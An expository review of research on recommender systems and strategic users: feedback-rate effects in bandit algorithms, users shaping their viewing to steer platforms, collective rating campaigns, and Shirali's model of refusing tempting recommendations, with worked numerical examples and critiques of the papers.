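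Items that get more reactions are not necessarily better. An excellent lecture may get no response, while a provocative post may draw comments from people who hated it. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm designed to maximise the user's utility that learns how good an item was for her only if she reacts. Each item has a feedback rate, the probability that showing it produces a reaction.

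The algorithm faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it has to keep trying different items to learn their value while mostly showing the ones that seem best. Dai and colleagues analyse only "no-regret" algorithms, whose average shortfall compared with always showing the single best item shrinks towards zero over time. By the usual standard, they all serve the user well in the long run.

Recommendation methods can treat the same item very differently. One method keeps showing an item until the user reacts, and only then decides what to show next, so content that draws fewer reactions gets more exposure. Suppose the method needs 20 reactions to establish that a video is worse than the alternatives. If half of all showings produce a reaction, it will show the video about 40 times before dropping it. If only one showing in 20 does, it will show an equally poor video about 400 times.

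Another method gives every item it tries a run of the same length, long enough to make at least one reaction almost certain, and learns from only one reaction, so exposure barely depends on the feedback rate. A third method gives longer runs to items with higher feedback rates, so provocative content gets more exposure. A team that judged the three methods only by their long-run shortfall could choose any of them without noticing this difference in exposure.

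Some algorithms don't consistently favour or disfavour items with high feedback rates. Dai and colleagues tested one on two items and found that a higher feedback rate reduced the worse item's exposure but increased the better item's. In simulations with 100 items and 1,000 rounds, all three algorithms they tested tended to show high-feedback items less often, with average correlations between −0.23 and −0.33. Those items still collected more reactions in total, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.74.

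The number of reactions matters because other people see them. If inflammatory posts get the most reposts, creators have a reason to write more of them, and each repost shows the post to a new audience. An algorithm can't fully prevent this by changing how often it shows each item. To serve the user well, it must show the best item nearly all the time, so if that item's feedback rate rises, so does its number of reactions.

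This mechanism harms the individual user less than the other mechanisms do, because she eventually sees mostly what is best for her. The harms that concern Dai and colleagues fall largely on other users and on the platform as a whole. Their proofs establish how exposure changes but do not measure any harm. They cite an empirical study by Agan and co-authors, which found that standard learning algorithms over-represent content from creators who resemble the user, apparently because users react to it more. That is the opposite of the pattern in the simulations, so a platform would have to test its own algorithm to find out which pattern it produces.

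The problem would not arise if every item had the same feedback rate. A platform could move closer to this by asking a random sample of viewers to rate what they had just seen, if enough of them answered. The method with runs of equal length evens out exposure without a survey, but it discards most of the reactions it receives and gives a weaker guaranteed limit on the user's losses while it learns.

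## What happens when the platform commits first and users adapt to it?

Real users, unlike those in Haupt's model of noisy readings, can change what they watch to correct the algorithm's mistakes about them. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models users who do this, drawing on a survey in which TikTok users described such tactics.

### Getting a well-meaning platform to recognise you

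The platform first commits to a policy, a rule that turns the record of what a user has watched into a recommendation. It then shows a new user a mixture of content during a cold start, and she decides how often to watch each kind. Finally, the platform applies the policy to her record and recommends one kind of content. She knows the policy, so during the cold start she weighs her enjoyment of a clip against how watching it will affect what she sees later. The platform's payoff is the user's own utility, so a conflict of interest can't explain any harm in the model.

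Haupt and colleagues compare two platforms. An anticipating platform knows how tastes are distributed, predicts how users will respond to each possible rule, and picks the best one. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the platform as leader. A naive platform assumes that users are myopic and that their records reflect their tastes, so it infers that a group that never watches music dislikes it. Users are at least as well off on average with the anticipating platform, because it could adopt the naive platform's rule.

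Suppose again that 30% of users want repair lessons and 70% want comedy. Lesson-seekers like 90% of lessons and no comedy, comedy fans like all comedy and no lessons, and both groups like 90% of music clips. During the cold start each user sees one clip of each kind on average, but may see none of a given kind. She gains 1 from watching a clip she likes, loses 1 from watching one she dislikes, and gets 0 from skipping. The later recommendations are worth 5 times the chance that she likes a clip of the recommended kind.

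In one equilibrium, a naive platform recommends lessons to anyone who watched a lesson or watched nothing, and comedy to everyone else. A lesson-seeker who follows her tastes might watch a music clip, happen to see no lessons, and end up with comedy. Her chance of getting lessons is 76%, and her expected utility is 5.2. If she skips all music, she is certain to get lessons and her utility is 5.4, so she skips music even though she likes it.

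Her behaviour appears to confirm the rule, because lesson-seekers never watch music and anyone who does must therefore be a comedy fan. The platform also infers that lesson-seekers dislike music, so it never considers music as a safe choice for users whose type it can't identify. The table shows how much worse the outcome is as a result.

| Platform's rule | Lesson-seeker's utility | Comedy fan's utility |
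|---|---|---|
| Naive rule, with lesson-seekers skipping music | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Music for everyone | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Comedy for those who watched comedy, music for the rest | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Even a platform that ignored its data and recommended music to everyone would serve both groups better. Haupt and colleagues make a similar point about their own example, where recommending mainstream content to everyone comes close to the best possible result. In the example used here, a naive platform could also reach the rule in the last row if users had followed their tastes from the start, because its data would then show that everyone likes music. The harm comes from the platform's mistaken belief, which users keep confirming by reacting to it.

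Minority users may also watch too much of their own group's content. Suppose the app has no music. A user who watches nothing is now more likely to be a comedy fan, so the platform gives her comedy, and a lesson-seeker has to watch at least one lesson to get more. Her chance of watching at least one is 59% if she watches only the lessons she likes, and 63% if she also watches the one in ten that she dislikes. Watching the bad lessons makes her worse off by 0.1 on average, but the better chance of getting more lessons makes her better off by 0.17. She therefore watches every lesson and appears to like them more than she does.

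In the paper's example, minority users both skip mainstream content and over-watch minority content. But under that example's rule, skipping mainstream content already guarantees the right recommendation, so over-watching would only make them worse off. The two tactics are better understood as alternatives, although a user might need both if neither alone guaranteed the right recommendation.

Haupt and colleagues also prove that, with two groups of users, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would be at least as well off if the other members stopped. One music clip counts against a lesson-seeker only because other lesson-seekers avoid music. No single user can change this, since the platform learns from the whole group.

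### Three remedies and their side effects

A platform that anticipates how users will adapt would need to know their true tastes, but most of its data comes from people who may be adjusting their behaviour. Haupt and colleagues therefore suggest three changes that require less knowledge.

One option is to give minorities extra weight, for instance by duplicating their records in the training data. In the version without music, suppose the platform copies lesson-seekers' records until they make up 51% of the data. It then recommends lessons to users who watched nothing. Each lesson-seeker gains about 1.8 in utility and no longer has to watch bad lessons, but each comedy fan loses about 1.8 on average, because 37% of them watch nothing and now get lessons. There are more comedy fans, so average utility falls. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that extra weighting can have this effect.

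Another remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises not to use certain views when it chooses a person's recommendations. If it ignored music views, lesson-seekers could watch music freely again. But it would lose a clue to who they are, and the result depends on what it shows to users it can't classify. A lesson-seeker's utility falls from 5.4 to about 4.5 if the platform shows those users comedy, but rises to 6.3 if it shows them music. The paper's general argument that such promises can't introduce worse outcomes relies on the assumption that taking options away from one player never creates new equilibria, which is false in some games.

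The platform could also change what it shows during the cold start. Content that users like more makes the cold start more pleasant, and content that divides the groups more sharply makes later recommendations more accurate. These two aims usually conflict. Everyone enjoys music, so showing it doesn't help the platform tell the groups apart. A comedy clip identifies the comedy fans but wastes the time of users who want lessons.

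All of these results assume that users know the platform's rule exactly. Haupt and colleagues point out that real users respond to their own theories of the algorithm, which may be wrong.

### Data that describes only one algorithm

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, study an indefinitely repeated interaction between a user and a platform whose aims may differ. In each round the platform makes a proposition, such as a film recommendation, the user responds with a behaviour, such as a click, and each receives a payoff. The platform has a finite set of user models, each of which gives the probability of every response to every proposition. It assigns each model a probability of being correct and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every response. Its algorithm uses them to choose the next proposition. The platform announces the algorithm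 and the set of models at the start, and the user then chooses her strategy.

A strategic user in this game works out which beliefs the platform will settle on and chooses the strategy that gives her the highest average payoff from then on. If she can't tell which of several beliefs it will settle on, she assumes it will be the one that is worst for her. Her payoff can also include a penalty for the effort of departing from her natural responses. She doesn't discount the future, so the platform can't discourage her by waiting longer before it uses her data.

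Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with a film service that earns 1 for every click. It has three user models: people who click only on horror, people who click only on comedy, and people who click on both. Suppose it offers ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes nine of the horror films and six of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model, and the service settles on the model of someone who clicks on both. It then recommends all 20 films equally often, and she clicks on 75% of its recommendations. If she ignores comedies, it recommends almost only horror, and she clicks on about 90%.

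Both the user and the platform gain from her strategy. The platform has no accurate model of her, so she steers it towards the available model that suits her best. Cen and colleagues prove that a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off than a myopic one would if the user and the platform have identical payoffs. The same is true if, as here, the platform counts clicks and the user gains or loses by the same amount depending on the item.

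The problem appears when the service considers changing its algorithm. Suppose it plans to hide ten violent or offensive films: six horror films that she likes and the four comedies that she doesn't. That leaves four horror films, three of which she likes, and six comedies, all of which she likes. Her record suggests that she would click on three-quarters of the horror films and none of the comedies, so the service predicts that her click rate will fall from 90% to 75% at best. In fact, she would start ignoring horror, get a feed of comedies, and click on all of them. The service would reject a change that benefited both her and the service, even though its record of her clicks was accurate.

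Cen and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can be nearly as large as the range of possible payoffs allows, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform's models can represent almost any behaviour. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often platforms make such errors. But with myopic users, a platform with a rich enough set of models can predict its payoff under a new algorithm to any precision, provided the algorithm responds smoothly to small changes in its beliefs.

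Adding user models can also reduce the platform's payoff. The film fan benefits because the service treats her as a pure horror fan. A new model might fit her pretence better but lead to recommendations she likes less. She would then have to pretend harder or change tactics, and the service could lose clicks.

Platforms sometimes respond by looking for signals that users don't control. If people click on "like" strategically, a platform can measure how long they pause on each post. Cen and colleagues warn that users who discover this will change how they scroll as well. They propose that platforms remove the reason for pretending, and they define a platform as κ-trustworthy if it meets two conditions:

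- The user can't improve her long-run payoff by behaving strategically.
- Her long-run payoff from behaving naturally is at least κ.

The second condition is necessary because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would meet the first. Users would have no reason to pretend, since their best response would always be to ignore the video. Trustworthiness doesn't require the platform and the user to have the same interests, and a platform can be trustworthy for one user and not for another.

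To meet these conditions, Cen and colleagues recommend better ways for users to give feedback and a choice of algorithms, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one. Someone who wants serious videos in the morning and silly ones at night could then show which she wants by switching feeds, without keeping two accounts. This should reduce her need to pretend, but if the platform also learned from her choice of feed, she would have reason to make that choice strategically too.

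### When both sides are still learning

The users in these models know what they like. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies a recommender and a user who both have to learn from experience. In each round the recommender offers a slate of items and the user picks one. Each side sees only its own payoff, which varies randomly around an average. The paper compares what each side earns with what it would earn in the Stackelberg equilibrium if both knew all the averages.

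They prove that the two sides can't both be sure of approaching these benchmarks, however long the game lasts. Suppose the recommender can offer gossip or lessons. The user gets almost nothing from either of two gossip clips, A and B, but the recommender gets 0.6 if she picks A and 0.2 if she picks B. With lessons, the recommender gets 0.5 and the user gets 0.6. The recommender therefore does best by offering gossip if she slightly prefers clip A, and lessons if she slightly prefers B.

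For any number of rounds, her preference between the clips could be too slight to detect in that time. If the recommender offers gossip and she prefers B, she loses almost 0.6 per round compared with her benchmark. If it offers lessons and she prefers A, the recommender loses 0.1 per round. The result arises because a difference that hardly matters to her greatly affects the recommender.

Donahue and colleagues therefore propose an easier benchmark that allows for small mistakes by the other side. Both sides can then keep their total losses over T rounds to roughly T^(2/3), and no pair of learning methods can guarantee slower growth. Playing a thousand times as many rounds reduces the average loss per round about tenfold. If any two outcomes that differ noticeably for one side also differ noticeably for the other, total losses can grow more slowly, at roughly √T, even against the original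 benchmark, and the same increase in rounds reduces the average loss about thirtyfold.

To achieve the T^(2/3) rate, the recommender waits for the user to stop experimenting before it starts learning. Until then, its results reflect her experiments as well as her tastes. In one standard method, a learner tries every option equally often and then commits to the one that did best. If both sides use this method and the recommender commits first, both can suffer losses that never shrink. This casts some doubt on Haupt and colleagues' cold start, in which the platform learns everything it will ever know about a user from her earliest choices, when she may not yet know which kinds of content she enjoys.

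### Changing other people's feeds

A platform's predictions for one user depend on what other users do, so people can also try to change each other's recommendations. Some TikTok users, for example, deliberately interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses those books. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) examines when such campaigns work.

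In this model, users' ratings form a grid with a row for each user and a column for each item. A rating stands for any interaction, such as a like or a view. The platform can't explore the whole grid, so it works with a simplified version that leaves out patterns weaker than some threshold. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which depends on how many people share the pattern and how high their ratings are.

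Suppose 40,000 majority users are split evenly among 100 popular items, and each user rates one item 5 and everything else 0. Each popular item has 400 fans, so its pattern has a strength of √(400 × 5²) = 100. Another 25 users like only one niche item, which they rate 4, so their pattern has a strength of √(25 × 4²) = 20. If the threshold is 50, the platform learns nothing about the niche item and recommends popular items to its 25 fans, who don't like them.

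Now suppose that 1,000 majority users, drawn evenly from the fans of the popular items, rate the niche item at 2 instead of 0. The strength of its pattern rises to about 65, which is above the threshold. The 25 fans now get the item they want, and majority users still get their own favourites, which they rate at 5. If these 1,000 users had rated the niche item above 5, the platform would have recommended it to them too. Fedorova and colleagues give a procedure for finding a rating that works, but it requires estimates of quantities such as the platform's threshold.

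The campaign also helps the platform. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, it now makes more of them. If it wants engagement, it gains 2,000 points in ratings, but this is nearly automatic because the model defines engagement as the sum of all ratings. Campaigners in the model also lose nothing by interacting with content they don't enjoy, so they will take part if they care even slightly about the minority. Haupt and colleagues do include a loss for users who watch things they dislike, and a similar loss here would make campaigns harder to sustain.

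Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books using the histories of 85,238 users, then retrained it on altered histories in which campaigners had added books by ten little-read authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended these authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test users who had chosen them. Afterwards, it recommended them to at least 90%, and overall accuracy barely changed. But each author had only 10 to 26 such test users, and the campaign included 80% of the users who read the most popular books. Real campaigns are unlikely to get such high participation, and the researchers did not test smaller ones.

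### What the leader knows

The models give the platform different amounts of knowledge and let it commit to different things.

| Model | What the platform knows | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues, anticipating | How tastes are distributed and how users will respond to any rule | A rule that turns viewing records into recommendations |
| Haupt and colleagues, naive | Viewing records, which it takes at face value | The rule that would be best if users were myopic |
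| Cen and colleagues | The user's past responses, interpreted through a fixed set of models | Its algorithm and its set of models |
| Donahue and colleagues | Its own noisy payoffs and, in some versions, the user's choices | A way of learning, with a new slate each round |
| Fedorova and colleagues | The strongest patterns in everyone's ratings | A procedure that recommends each user's top estimated item |

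Only the anticipating platform starts out knowing enough to predict how users will respond, and so to benefit from moving first. A naive platform probably can't become an anticipating one just by collecting more viewing records. Earlier research had shown that a player who starts out uninformed can learn to earn a leader's full payoff through repeated play against opponents who respond myopically, but *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) finds that this is generally impossible when the opponents are strategic too. Although the naive platform moves first, its users are the ones who predict how the other side will respond, and Shirali's model formally makes them the leaders.

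## What must a user do to steer an algorithm that wants engagement?

Shirali considers a user with inconsistent preferences whose feed comes from an algorithm that maximises engagement, and works out when she should decline a tempting recommendation to get better ones later. The answer depends on the burden of alignment, which is the shortest effective horizon at which steering the algorithm is worth what she gives up.

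### The rules of the game

In each step, the algorithm recommends an item and the user's system 2 decides whether to engage. If she engages, system 1 determines how long she continues, and she receives a reward that measures her utility. If she declines, neither she nor the algorithm gets anything from that step. Either way, the algorithm updates its beliefs about her type before the next step.

An "item" can be a whole run of autoplayed songs, because system 2 makes no further decision until the run ends. If the songs have a moreishness of 0.9, as Kleinberg and colleagues define it, the average run lasts ten songs.

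Shirali's main results concern two kinds of item, a and b. Item a is more tempting, so everyone who engages with it continues for longer than they would with b. Some types of user get a higher reward from b, and the rest get a higher reward from a.

The listener from the first section wants calm music while she works, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose her rewards and the average runs are as follows.

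| | Singer's songs (a) | Calm music (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Average run, in songs | 10 | 4 |
| Reward to someone who is working | 4 | 5 |

The singer's songs are worth something to her at work, but less than calm music. Other listeners are relaxing. Their runs have the same average lengths, but they get more from the singer. The algorithm's payoff is the number of songs played, so it is highest when everyone listens to the singer.

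Each type of user commits to a probability of engaging with each kind of item. The algorithm knows these probabilities but not the user's type. It recommends whatever brings the most engagement, discounting future engagement by its own factor. The types' commitments must also form an equilibrium among themselves. To exclude odd cases, Shirali assumes that users always engage with the kind of item they find most rewarding, and that they occasionally decline the other kind only if this discourages the algorithm from recommending it.

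### How much refusal it takes

Suppose the algorithm can detect with certainty that the listener is working. If she accepts the singer with probability f, recommending the singer yields 10f songs on average, and recommending calm music yields 4. The algorithm therefore recommends calm music only if f is below 40%. A listener who rejects the singer half the time loses half her reward without changing the recommendation, because the singer still yields five songs on average, more than calm music does.

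Usually the algorithm isn't sure of her type. Theorem 4.1 in the paper shows that its best policy is then a simple linear rule. It gives each type a score h, multiplies the score by the probability λ that the user is of that type, and adds up the results. If the total is zero or more, it recommends item a. The score is:

h = (1 − γ) × (f_a L_a − f_b L_b) / [(1 − γf_a)(1 − γf_b)]

Here γ is the algorithm's discount factor, f_a and f_b are the probabilities that the type engages with a and b, and L_a and L_b are the average lengths of those engagements. The difference f_a L_a − f_b L_b is the extra engagement the algorithm expects from recommending a instead of b in the next step. The other terms adjust for later steps, including what the algorithm will learn from a refusal.

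If γ is 0.5, a relaxing listener who accepts everything has a score of 12, and a working listener who always refuses the singer has a score of −4. The algorithm will therefore open with the singer unless working listeners outnumber relaxing ones by at least three to one.

Comparing the two possible openings gives the same threshold. If the algorithm opens with calm music, everyone accepts it, and the algorithm earns 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 by continuing to play it. If it opens with the singer, it earns 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 from a relaxing listener. A working listener refuses, which reveals her type. The algorithm earns nothing from her in the first step, then 0.5 × 8 = 4 from calm music. When 75% of listeners are working, opening with the singer earns an average of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8, the same as opening with calm music.

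### When she never has to refuse

The steerable set contains the engagement probabilities for the less rewarding item that would lead the algorithm to recommend a type's preferred item from the start. By Theorem 5.1, a single linear inequality determines this set. For working listeners, it is:

λL_b − m − f(λL_a − γm) ≥ 0

The margin m is the total that all other types contribute to the algorithm's rule. By Corollary 5.2, the set is non-empty only if λL_b is at least m, and it then runs from complete refusal up to some limit. If relaxing listeners accept everything, m is 12 × (1 − λ), so λ must again be at least 75%.

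When working listeners make up 80% of the population, the algorithm opens with calm music as long as they would accept the singer no more than about 12% of the time. Nothing then leads it to switch, so they never have to refuse anything. Even a completely myopic working listener benefits, because her type is common enough that the algorithm treats her as one by default. The relaxing listeners now get calm music and must decide whether refusing it is worth the wait.

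A more patient algorithm is harder to steer in this example. The 75% threshold falls to 60% if the algorithm counts only the current step, and rises to about 94% if its discount factor is 0.9. This is because playing the singer to a working listener wastes only one step, while playing calm music to a relaxing listener who accepts it loses six songs at every step. Shirali observes that, for a fixed margin, a more patient algorithm can enlarge the steerable set. Here the margin grows with the algorithm's patience, which outweighs that effect.

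### How far ahead she must look

Now suppose that only half the listeners are working. Their steerable set is empty, so the algorithm opens with the singer whatever they do. A refusal is still useful, because relaxing listeners never refuse the singer. One refusal therefore identifies the listener as working, and the algorithm plays calm music from then on.

Over n steps, refusing once gives her 5(n − 1), and accepting the singer every time gives her 4n.

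| Steps | Refuse once, then calm music | Accept the singer throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 495 | 400 |

Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five steps ahead. Discounting leads to the same number. Compared with having calm music from the start, a refusal costs her 5 once. Giving in costs her 1 at every step, and with discounting those losses add up to her effective horizon. She should refuse if the horizon is longer than 5. In general, the critical horizon is:

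r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) and r(b) are her rewards from the two items. Shirali shows that the same threshold applies, when other users' margin is large enough, if she starts with an item she happened to come across.

Refusing only some of the time is never the listener's best plan here. A single refusal reveals her type, so if refusing is worthwhile at all, she does better to refuse immediately. With a horizon of 10, she loses 5 by refusing immediately and about 5.3 by accepting the singer just under 40% of the time, because each acceptance delays the switch.

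To measure the loss from short-sightedness, Shirali uses regret, the undiscounted difference between what a user earns and what she would have earned with unlimited patience. A listener whose horizon exceeds 5 loses only the points from one refusal, so her regret stays constant however long she listens. A listener with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer, which gives the algorithm maximum engagement even though she formally leads the game. She falls one point further behind at each step, and after 100 steps her regret is 95.

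By Corollary 5.4, regret is constant if and only if the horizon exceeds the critical value. This is best read as a condition for guaranteed success, because a type with a non-empty steerable set gets its preferred item no matter how short its horizon is.

How much a user must do to steer the algorithm depends on how close the two rewards are. In the next table, the reward from calm music stays at 5 and the reward from the singer varies.

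| Reward from the singer | Critical horizon | Loss per step from giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 50 | 0.1 |

A user needs the most patience to steer away from items that are almost as good as the alternative, and each of those items does her little harm. If the singer's songs made her worse off, she would refuse them without thinking about the future. So a long critical horizon is not evidence of a large loss. Small losses become serious when they accumulate, as they do for the listener who gives in for 100 steps.

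The critical horizon doesn't depend on the length of a run, but longer runs make the algorithm harder to steer in other ways. If the singer's runs lasted 100 songs instead of 10, the listener would have to keep her acceptance rate below 4% to discourage the algorithm, and working listeners would have to make up about 98% of the population to get calm music from the start.

### What a small button adds

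Suppose the app adds a button for telling the algorithm "not what I want now". Pressing it takes effort worth 0.1 and has no direct benefit, so it is a costly signal. The listener can press it whether or not she accepts the recommendation.

Without the button, refusing the singer both reveals that she is working and means that recommending the singer no longer maximises engagement. The button can reveal that she is working, but she still has to refuse often, because even with that information the algorithm would recommend the singer if she accepted often enough. By Theorem 6.2, her best strategy is to press the button whenever the algorithm offers the singer and to accept just under 40% of the time.

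The first step is now worth about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 to her on average, instead of 0, and calm music follows as before. Over n steps she gets 1.5 + 5(n − 1), which is more than 4n when n is above 3.5, so the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The next table shows her discounted loss compared with having calm music from the start.

| Response to the singer | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 4 | Horizon of 10 |
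|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every time | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Refuse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Press the button and accept 40% of the time | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With the button, the listener with a horizon of 4 steers the algorithm instead of giving in. The listener with a horizon of 10 would have steered it anyway, but now gives up less to do so. Both benefit because accepting a song no longer suggests that they want more like it. Without the button, a listener who accepted the singer had to wait for another chance to show the algorithm that she was working.

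Corollary 6.4 gives the general formula for a signal with cost c:

critical horizon = [r(b) − (r(a) × L_b/L_a − c)] / (r(b) − r(a))

It applies when c is less than r(a) × L_b/L_a, which is 1.6 in the example. If c were higher, she would lose less by refusing than by using the button, so she would ignore the button.

The formula also implies that the button helps least against the most tempting content. If the singer's runs lasted 100 songs, the listener could accept only 4% of the time. That would be worth 0.16 before subtracting the effort of pressing the button, and the critical horizon would fall only from 5 to 4.94.

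In this example, a listener who is relaxing has no reason to press the button when the singer comes on, since she would only get calm music. The signal therefore doesn't need a cost to be credible, whereas costly signals in economics are often credible because they cost more for people who would send them dishonestly. A free button would work slightly better, with a critical horizon of 3.4.

Shirali borrows the idea that wasted effort can serve as a signal from *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008), which studies how to allocate goods when participants' payments go to waste. The paper finds that in some settings a lottery does best and wasteful payments don't help. Likewise, the music app should use the button that takes the least effort, unless some users would gain by misusing it.

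Shirali's claim that pressing the button can enlarge the steerable set when other users' behaviour works against the user appears to be backwards, because the paper's own inequality implies the opposite. When 80% of listeners are working, a listener can accept up to 11.8% of the singer's songs and still get calm music from the start if she doesn't plan to press the button, but only 10% if she would always press it. This is because the algorithm risks less by trying the singer first if she is going to reveal her type immediately. Listeners in this position can leave the button alone, so it doesn't harm them.

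### Can users keep to the plan?

The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate anyone's horizon, so its practical value depends on its assumptions. One is that system 2 always decides whether to engage, even though system 1 controls what happens next. If impulse instead overrode the listener's decision to refuse one time in ten, steering would be only slightly harder for her. If it did so more than 40% of the time, the algorithm would keep offering the singer even after detecting that she was working, and no amount of patience would help. Autoplay that crosses from one kind of content to another would weaken her position in the same way, because it removes her chance to decline.

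Shirali also treats each type as a single player, so when working listeners change their strategy, the algorithm's estimate of the whole group changes too. Real listeners decide separately, and that difference matters much more for the button than for plain refusal.

If the algorithm treats a refusal as a sign that someone is working, each sufficiently patient listener has her own reason to refuse. The button, however, gives her an incentive to cheat. Once she has pressed it, accepting the singer with certainty gives her 3.9 in that step instead of 1.5, and she still expects calm music next. If every working listener did this, the algorithm would learn that people who press the button always accept the singer, and it would stop responding to the button. The critical horizon of 3.5 therefore assumes that listeners hold back after pressing the button, though none has a reason of her own to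 do so.

A reputation can sometimes replace a formal commitment. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers a long-run player whose opponents think she might always follow the strategy she would most like to commit to. As her discount factor approaches one, her guaranteed payoff approaches what she would earn as a leader. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) shows that, in one class of games, this works even if her opponents remember very little of her past. A platform that used only recent data might therefore still adapt to a user's refusals.

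These results give limited support to Shirali's assumption. They require a very patient player, but the users who struggle in Shirali's model are the impatient ones. They also assume short-run opponents, whereas the recommender plans ahead. Finally, Levine and Fudenberg's strategy is pure, such as "always refuse", while accepting just under 40% of the time is a mixed strategy.

The paper adds that its result needs modification when opponents can't tell certain strategies apart. This happens when the steerable set is non-empty. The algorithm plays only calm music, so it never observes whether working listeners would refuse the singer. A platform that occasionally tried other content would find out, but it would also show some users what they don't want.

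### Who adapts to whom?

Whether users can lead also depends on how quickly each side changes its behaviour. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who adapt to an automated decision rule, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. In this setting, the side that changes more slowly leads. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers adjust their emails to it, and its designer is the leader. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted, which makes them the leaders.

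Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, when both sides learn, they reach the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and came back. In one standard prediction problem, both sides do better when users lead.

This supports Shirali's order of moves within a session, where a feed reacts to each skip and a person's habits change slowly. That order fits less well when a platform revises its objective or adds a button, since users then adapt to a decision the platform has already made. The decision-maker in Zrnic and colleagues' model also chooses how often to update, so users may lead only because the platform allows it.

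### What the algorithm and the user know

The assumption that the algorithm knows every type's strategy is most plausible for common types with stable habits. A platform would have less evidence about rare types, and less about what a button press means than about what a skip means. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes that only a small percentage of users give explicit feedback, and that more expressive users are over-represented among them.

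The algorithm in the model also learns only from whether a user engages, not from how long she stays, even though it maximises engagement time. If working listeners tended to stop the singer sooner than relaxing ones, a real platform could use this to identify them. These listeners would then need to refuse the singer less often to reveal their type, but they would still have to make the singer unprofitable.

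The model assumes that users know exactly how rewarding each item is, but small mistakes about this can have large effects. A listener who believes the singer is worth 4.5 to her, when the true figure is 4, will think that steering requires a horizon of 10 instead of 5. If her actual horizon is 7, she will give in when she should have refused. She may also not know how good calm music is if the algorithm has never played it to her, and such uncertainty can be harmful in games where both sides are still learning.

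Her interests stay fixed during a session, which makes a refusal more valuable than it would be if her plans could change. Suppose her discount factor is 0.85, which gives a horizon of about 6.7 steps, and there is a 10% chance that she closes the app after each step. Her effective discount factor is then 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which shortens her horizon to about 4.3 steps, so refusing the singer is no longer worthwhile.

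The algorithm in the model also starts each session with the same beliefs, so she takes the loss from refusing every time. A session with fewer than five steps could never make up for that loss, even for someone with unlimited patience. A service that remembered earlier sessions would spread the loss over many days. But if it relied too heavily on her refusals at work, it would play her calm music in the evening, when she wants the singer.

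The model also simplifies by measuring the horizon in decisions rather than minutes, which may make steering look harder than it is. A working day with room for 100 songs could hold ten runs of the singer, worth 40 in total, or 25 runs of calm music, worth 125. If declining a song takes no time, she should clearly refuse the singer. The model can subtract the value of her time from the reward for the singer, but she still gets the same number of decisions whichever music she hears.

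### More than two kinds of item

When there are only two kinds of item, a user who gets the recommender to stop showing one kind will be shown the other. In a real catalogue, a listener who refuses the singer might be shown a similar one and have to refuse again.

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, asked whether a user can get a system with many items to recommend a particular one at all. They call an item reachable if some permitted change to her ratings would make the system recommend it, and they measure the difficulty of reaching it by how large or unlikely that change is. Their analysis covers systems that give each item a list of numerical features, estimate how much weight a user puts on each feature, and recommend the items with the highest weighted totals.

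A recommender that maximises engagement can make some items unreachable for everyone. Suppose it scores three songs for calmness and catchiness. One song scores 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. Whatever positive weights a listener gives the two qualities, one of the first two songs has a higher weighted total than the third. If the system recommends only its top choice, someone who wants a moderately calm, moderately catchy song can't get it by changing her ratings, however patient she is.

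Dean and colleagues also derive a condition under which a user can reach every item. If each item is reachable by someone and ratings can take any value, she only needs to be able to change as many suitably varied ratings as the system has features. Two ratings would be enough in a system with two features, but she might need 50 in a system with 50, and the results don't guarantee that she would enjoy the items she had to rate. Shirali's single refusal is therefore closer to the minimum than to what a user would typically have to do.

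### Would the platform offer the button?

In Shirali's model, the algorithm responds to the signal only because doing so increases engagement. A listener who presses the button has committed to accept the singer so rarely that calm music brings more plays. The algorithm would not respond to a press from someone who sincerely preferred calm music but accepted the singer half the time. It would also never respond by suggesting that the listener stop listening, because that would bring no plays.

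The model assumes the button exists and doesn't cover whether a platform would want to add it. In the example, with an algorithm discount factor of 0.5 and half the listeners working, the platform gains from the button with some listeners and loses with others. A listener with a horizon above 5 would refuse the singer without the button. Adding it raises what the platform earns from her from 4 to 8, because she then accepts the singer some of the time in the first step. A listener with a horizon between 3.5 and 5 would give in without the button, so adding it lowers what the platform earns from her from 20 to 8.

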